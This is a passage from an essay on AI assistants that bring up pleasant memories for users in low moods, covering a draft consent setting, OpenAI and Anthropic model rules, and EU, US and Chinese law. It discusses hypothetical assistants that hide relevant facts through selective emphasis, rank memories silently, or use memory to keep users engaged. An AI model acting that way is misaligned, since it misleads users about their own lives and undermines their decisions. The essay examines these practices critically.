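People also have to predict which topics will hurt before they can block them, or else find out when the assistant brings them up. Brian Del Rosario, whose chatbot kept mentioning his divorce, ended up using separate chatbots for separate parts of his life. His workaround suggests that many people would find it easier to list the few topics an assistant may bring up than all the topics it may not.

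### A setting in plain words, and where it strains

A company could offer a setting like this one, which would be off until an adult user turned it on:

> **Good memories on bad days**
>
> If you say you feel low, the assistant may offer you a good memory to cheer you up. It will choose from a list you have checked, and you can leave out any person, topic or time. These memories will not give you a balanced picture of your life. The assistant will ask first, and will offer at most one memory a day. If you say no, it will stop for the day. You can turn this off at any time, in any mood. If you ask for advice, the assistant will tell you what matters to your decision, good or bad. If you may be in danger, it will stop offering memories and help you reach a person. Once a month, you will see which memories it offered. After three months, the setting turns off unless you renew it.

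The assistant can tell the job seeker that "always" is wrong without this setting, which covers the further step of choosing a memory because it is pleasant. The setting applies only after the user says they feel low, so the assistant doesn't have to guess their mood from their writing. People who hide their low moods will get nothing from it, which is a real loss, but if the assistant guessed, it would also try to cheer up many people who never wanted help.

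When a user wants advice about resigning, the assistant clearly has to mention both the nine-month job search and the two offers, whatever the user has agreed to hear on bad days.

Advance consent is a harder case. The job seeker turns the setting on one Sunday when they feel good. On Thursday, after another rejection, the assistant brings up a memory, and the job seeker tells it to leave them alone. One could argue that the assistant should follow the Sunday decision, because the job seeker was thinking clearly when they made it and foresaw this situation. Ulysses made a similar decision when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens and told them to ignore him if he begged for release.

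Some people with serious mental illness want arrangements of that kind. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) asked people in the UK with bipolar disorder about documents in which they would ask in advance to be treated when ill, even if they refused at the time. Of the 565 who explained their views, 82% were in favour, and most of those said their thinking became distorted during an episode.

The comparison doesn't apply to a sad evening. Ulysses would have died, and someone with an untreated manic episode can lose their savings or their marriage, but a user who misses a happy memory loses very little. The user may also refuse on Thursday because they know how the memory feels now, which they didn't know on Sunday. As the studies of depression showed, a happy memory can make a depressed person sadder, and that person will probably notice before anyone else does. So the assistant should accept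 the refusal without arguing. The setting stays on for later days unless the user cancels it. If they cancel it in a low mood and regret it, they can turn it back on in a few seconds.

Ulysses is a better model for the elated user about to put their savings into a cryptocurrency. They could ask in advance to be reminded of the $8,000 they lost last time, even if they are sure they won't want the reminder then. The assistant could reasonably give it once before accepting a refusal, because much more is at stake and the reminder bears on the decision. This would need its own setting, since people who want cheering up haven't asked to be calmed down.

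The draft is weakest on slow change over months. A user can welcome each of ninety reminders and still not want their combined effect, which may be a flattering picture of their working life. The monthly review and the three-month limit are meant to catch this, but the user decides whether to renew after their view has shifted, and may approve of the setting partly because of that shift. The review would work better if it also listed some relevant memories that the assistant had left out. Many users would find such a list depressing to receive every month, and some would reasonably choose not to read it.

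The list can also go out of date. In May, a parent might approve a memory of a beach holiday with their child, and the child might die in June. If the assistant then asks, "Would you like a good memory?", the parent may say yes and be reminded of the holiday. If it names the memory in the question, it has already brought it up. Asking whether they would like a memory "about work" or "about friends" helps a little. The assistant should also stop using the list once a user mentions a death or a separation, and wait until they have reviewed it, but nothing in the setting protects a user who never mentions the loss.

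Children can't use the draft setting, and a parent's agreement wouldn't change that. OpenAI lets a parent or guardian manage some memory controls on a linked teenager's account, which makes sense for turning memory off. But letting a parent turn on cheerful reminders would let them arrange to change the teenager's mood, perhaps about a quarrel between the two of them. According to Hindustan Times, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, has drafted a bill that would wipe a chatbot's memory between a teenager's sessions, to prevent the chatbot from building on a harmful state of mind. That would also remove any record of what had helped, though a sad teenager could still ask an assistant to remind them of something good from earlier in the same conversation.

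Consent given on an ordinary day is a poor guide in a crisis. The veterans in the Virtual Hope Box trial were at high risk, but they were seeing clinicians, who could notice if a photo of an estranged daughter was doing harm. An assistant alone with a suicidal user can't rely on a clinician to notice, so under the draft it would stop choosing memories and help the user reach a person. If the user asks for a collection they made with a therapist, the assistant should still provide it, along with the offer of help.

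Stopping the reminders also doesn't make the assistant forget. OpenAI says that even with memory turned off, it still makes limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Users may well welcome this if it helps an assistant recognise that they are in danger. But the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT's memory "stockpiled intimate personal details" about him and used them to keep him engaged. Ireri cautions that a link between memory features and harm is hard to prove. A company that keeps a safety exception should tell users what it covers in the same setting, and should never use the exception to choose happy memories that might keep someone talking.

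## What do AI companies' rules and the law say about it?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules allow an assistant to openly tell a job seeker about their two offers, but not to hide the nine-month job search from someone who is about to resign. The rules are much less clear about software that quietly favours happy memories for months. The law permits more than either company does. The European Union bans manipulation by AI only when likely to cause significant harm, and American laws on companion chatbots mostly deal with suicide risk and with reminding users that they aren't talking to a person.

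### Is a user's well-being an "agenda"?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, says the assistant must never steer the user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". The ways of steering it lists include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". The word "viewpoints" suggests that OpenAI was thinking mainly of public controversies, and many of the examples are about subjects like taxes and affirmative action. But the stated reason for the rule, that forming opinions is a core part of autonomy and personal identity, applies at least as strongly to someone's opinion of themselves.

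It is harder to say whether cheering someone up is an agenda of the assistant's *own*. Another rule, "No other objectives", allows the assistant to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions, which include the Spec itself. OpenAI tells it to assume by default that a user's long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. Correcting "I always fail" clearly serves truth-seeking, but feeling cheerful isn't one of the listed goals.

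OpenAI's Model Spec says that when mental health comes up, the assistant should be supportive and reinforce the user's positive behaviour, but avoid unrealistic reassurance and help the user feel heard instead of trying to "fix" the problem. It marks as a violation a reply telling a suicidal user that life has many great things to live for and that it is important to be positive. In a milder example, the assistant's approved reply to a lonely user is to ask what would help most right now. Comfort is therefore part of the assistant's job, but a designer who picks a target mood for users who haven't asked for one is probably giving the assistant an agenda.

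One example OpenAI approves is very close to mood-incongruent resurfacing. A user who is furious about missed promotions wants a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. Before writing it, the assistant reminds the user that they have said they want a stable income and are saving for a home. The user didn't ask for this stored information, and it runs against their mood, but the assistant chose it because it bears on the decision. OpenAI adds that the assistant should raise such conflicts briefly, without trying to persuade, and then respect the user's decision. The example supports mentioning the nine-month search and would support reminding the elated investor of the $8,000 loss, but it doesn't support mentioning a dinner with a friend.

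### Who can switch the honesty rule off?

Under the Spec's rule against lying, the assistant must not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth, so leaving out the nine months breaks the rule. The assistant also may not covertly pursue a goal that materially affects what it tells people, "without disclosure and consent at the relevant authority level".

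The last few words matter because the relevant authority may not be the user. OpenAI ranks its own instructions first, then those of outside developers, then those of users. The honesty rule is a default that any of them can override with an explicit instruction. A user could say "only tell me good things tonight", and the assistant could comply. But a company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models could also instruct the model to mention only happy memories and not to tell the user. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer orders a bot to conceal which model it runs on, and the bot is right to obey. OpenAI notes that using a model to mislead people may still violate its separate usage policies.

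OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's commitment never to use its own hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT.

A second gap, which is harder to close, is that the Spec covers only the model, and OpenAI counts memory among the product features outside it. Suppose the retrieval software adds a bonus for happy memories and passes the model only the two offers. The model withholds nothing, because it never saw the rejections, so it could follow every rule while the user received a one-sided history. The rules would cover this case only if OpenAI applied the same standard to the retrieval software.

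The wording on engagement also has a gap. In the October 2025 text, the list of forbidden goals includes revenue and selling upgrades but not time spent in the app. The list is open-ended, so the omission doesn't make engagement a permitted goal, and in March 2026 OpenAI described the same section as a commitment not to optimise for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That commitment rules out keeping a tired user up with "one more thing". But someone has to decide which time is beneficial, and a company could easily persuade itself that a user benefits from another ten minutes of happy memories.

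The section "Respect real-world ties" offers firmer protection because neither developers nor users can override it. The assistant may not build a relationship that undermines the user's desire for human company, or initiate "undue emotional familiarity". A system that always brought up the job offers instead of the dinner, because people reminded of a friend tend to close the app, would fit badly with this rule.

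OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a December 2025 update added principles for users under 18, and an update on 18 August 2026 clarified, among other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. "I always fail" is such a premise, although nothing in the notes suggests that OpenAI had self-assessments in mind.

### How Anthropic separates compassion from deception

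Anthropic gives its assistant, Claude, a more direct reason to care about how users feel. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's helpfulness to come from care for people's long-term flourishing, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Claude is supposed to weigh users' well-being even if its instructions don't mention it, whereas OpenAI's assistant needs a basis for doing so in its instructions. This leaves Claude freer to mention the dinner without being asked. But Claude should also treat users as adults who can decide what is good for them, and it shouldn't impose its own idea of a good life.

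Anthropic published the document on 21 January 2026, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. It also has a section on honesty, and two passages in the document seem to conflict. One forbids Claude to create false impressions, including through selective emphasis or technically true statements. The other concerns someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks if they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight makes things look clearer than they were and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared. Anthropic describes this as avoiding deception while "choosing which things to emphasize and how to frame them compassionately".

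The passages are consistent if emphasis may change what a person dwells on but may not give them false beliefs. The pet's owner doesn't end up thinking the illness was untreatable. Similarly, if the job seeker asks whether they are bad at interviews, Claude could begin with the two offers, as long as the job seeker doesn't end up believing that they usually succeed.

The pet example is a narrow precedent because the owner asked a painful question and both comforting remarks help to answer it. Claude doesn't change the subject to a nice holiday. Doing so wouldn't create a false belief, so the ban on deception wouldn't forbid it, but the example doesn't recommend it either.

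The example also covers only a single reply, so it gives little guidance on the silent ranking, which misleads through the combined effect of many reminders. Claude may not be able to see which memories it mentioned last month. A more useful line in the January text is that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. That test should concern anyone who designs a hidden bonus for happy memories.

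Askell and Carlsmith are blunter than OpenAI about engagement. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described, so these documents are better evidence of what the companies intend than of how the models will behave. The documents may still have legal force, because American consumer protection law forbids deceptive business practices, which can include breaking a public promise. A company would surely reply that it had stated an aim and not a guarantee.

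Google, Meta and Microsoft don't seem to have published anything as detailed about which true things an assistant may emphasise. Google's policy guidelines for Gemini mostly list harmful outputs to avoid, such as instructions for self-harm. Google DeepMind's safety framework has covered "harmful manipulation" since September 2025, but only for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a scale far larger than one job seeker's mood on a bad evening.

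Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, a proposal from a research organisation, fits the interview case better. It would let an AI adviser raise something the user hadn't asked about if it did so openly, for example by saying that it was flagging the point separately. The threshold for speaking up would depend on the stakes and on how receptive the user was likely to be. On the night before someone resigns, a nine-month job search that used up their savings would easily meet that threshold.

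### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 5(1)(a), a practice is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
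3. The person therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The counterexample in which the assistant openly mentions a memory doesn't meet the first condition. The user can see the memory, so it isn't subliminal, and telling someone a relevant fact is hardly a manipulative technique.

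The silent ranking might meet the first condition, since the user doesn't know how the system picks the memories. The Act doesn't define "manipulative", but guidelines that the European Commission issued in February 2025 describe techniques that undermine a person's autonomy and contrast them with lawful persuasion, which is transparent. The later conditions are harder to meet, partly because feeling better isn't a decision. If the job seeker prepares less for interviews after six months of praise, a regulator would have to show that the ranking caused this and that the harm was significant. The only evidence might be the job seeker's own account of why they prepared less.

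The omitted search comes closest to a violation. The reply misleads a user who is making a decision and might well have waited if they had known about the nine months, and a long spell without income could be significant financial harm. It is doubtful whether the omission counts as "purposefully" manipulative, particularly if no designer planned it and the model just tends to comfort people. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a system can count as purposefully manipulative because it picked up manipulative techniques in training, for instance by learning what human raters reward, even if its provider never intended that. A provider that took proper steps to prevent the behaviour is in a better position. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law's words mean.

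One of the Commission's examples seems to favor well-meant influence. In it, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The users may suffer some discomfort and stress, but the Commission doesn't regard this as significant harm, because it is temporary and the long-term benefits outweigh it. A company could argue that cheering up discouraged people is similar, but the comparison is weak, because smokers who use such a chatbot presumably want to quit, and the benefits of quitting are far better established than those of happy memories chosen by software.

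Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Low mood isn't listed, but long-term depression could count as a disability and severe poverty as an economic situation, so the same reminder might be treated differently depending on who received it. Recent bereavement doesn't obviously fit any category, although a grieving person may be easier to influence than most.

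The Act's introduction says that these bans shouldn't affect lawful medical practice, such as psychological treatment that follows medical standards and has the patient's explicit consent. The bans therefore shouldn't affect a therapist who helps a patient build a digital hope box. This exception doesn't cover a general-purpose assistant just because its users ticked a consent box, since the assistant isn't providing treatment under medical standards. But the assistant needs the exception only if it meets the conditions of one of the bans.

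Ordinary consumer law may be a greater threat to companies whose assistants bring up memories to keep people using them. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices covers practices that distort consumers' "transactional decisions", and it doesn't require significant harm. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission treats continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as such a decision. Using a personal memory to stop someone from logging off could therefore plausibly fall under the directive. The directive is much less useful to the person who quit their job, because resigning isn't a transaction between a consumer and a trader.

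### When a mood becomes sensitive data

A rule that responds to low moods has to detect them, which raises a separate legal problem in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data and to tell people what it uses the data for. A record that a user's low mood was 0.7 out of 1 on Thursday is personal data. So a European company that chose memories to change people's moods would have to disclose that purpose, though not necessarily how much extra weight it gave happy memories.

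The requirements are stricter for health data, which includes mental health. A company needs explicit consent to use it, with a few exceptions. A note that someone has depression is clearly health data, but a note that they were disappointed about an interview probably isn't. A month of nightly notes about low moods falls in between, because together they could come close to a diagnosis. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that information can be sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only by inference, so a company can't avoid the rule just by leaving out the word "depression".

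The GDPR also restricts companies from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. Someone who told an assistant about a job offer to get help with a thank-you email might not expect the company to use that information months later to change their mood. The regulation gives users a right to see and correct their data, so the job seeker could challenge a note like "finds interviews hard".

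The AI Act adds rules on emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The rules cover an assistant that detects sadness from a tremor in the user's voice, but not one that infers it from a typed message like "I feel like a failure". Whoever deploys an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it. The Act bans these systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A company assistant that cheered up employees because they sounded sad would probably be illegal in the EU, even if every employee liked it.

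The United States has no general federal privacy law. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, one of the stricter state laws, covers mental health information, including what a company infers. It requires consent to collect more of this data than is needed to provide the service the person asked for. Under this law, whether cheering someone up is part of what they asked for would be a legal question as well as a moral one.

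### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An ordinary assistant might move closer to that definition if it began asking discouraged users how they felt and bringing up their old successes.

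The law would require the operator to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. It doesn't restrict which memories the companion brings up.

California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and has similar requirements, with extra protection for users the operator knows are minors, such as reminders to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier draft of the bill would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other techniques that encourage more use. That provision would have mattered most for assistants that bring up memories to keep people engaged, but legislators removed it before the bill passed.

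China's internet regulator went further in its draft rules on human-like AI services, published for comment in December 2025. The draft would bar providers from using emotional manipulation that harms users' mental health, setting "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions, or making dependence a design goal. Services offering emotional companionship would have to let users leave easily, which would rule out most of the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. But providers would also have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and step in when someone was in extreme distress. This would require them to monitor moods that European law gives them reasons not to record.

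### Harm without a decision

The law offers little help to a depressed user who feels sadder after an assistant brings up a happy memory. The EU's ban on manipulation applies only if the user goes on to make a harmful decision, and the New York and California protocols help only if the user is suicidal. Under both companies' rules, the reminder would count as honest and probably as kind. The user could try to sue for negligence or a defective product, as families are doing over ChatGPT, but those cases involve deaths and other severe harm. It would be much harder to win damages for feeling sadder for an evening.

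None of these texts limits how one-sided a long series of true reminders can be. The closest existing rule is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to explain the main factors that decide what their recommendation systems show people. That duty applies to platforms that spread users' content to the public, so it probably doesn't require an assistant choosing from one person's private history to explain why it mentioned the two job offers and not the three rejections.
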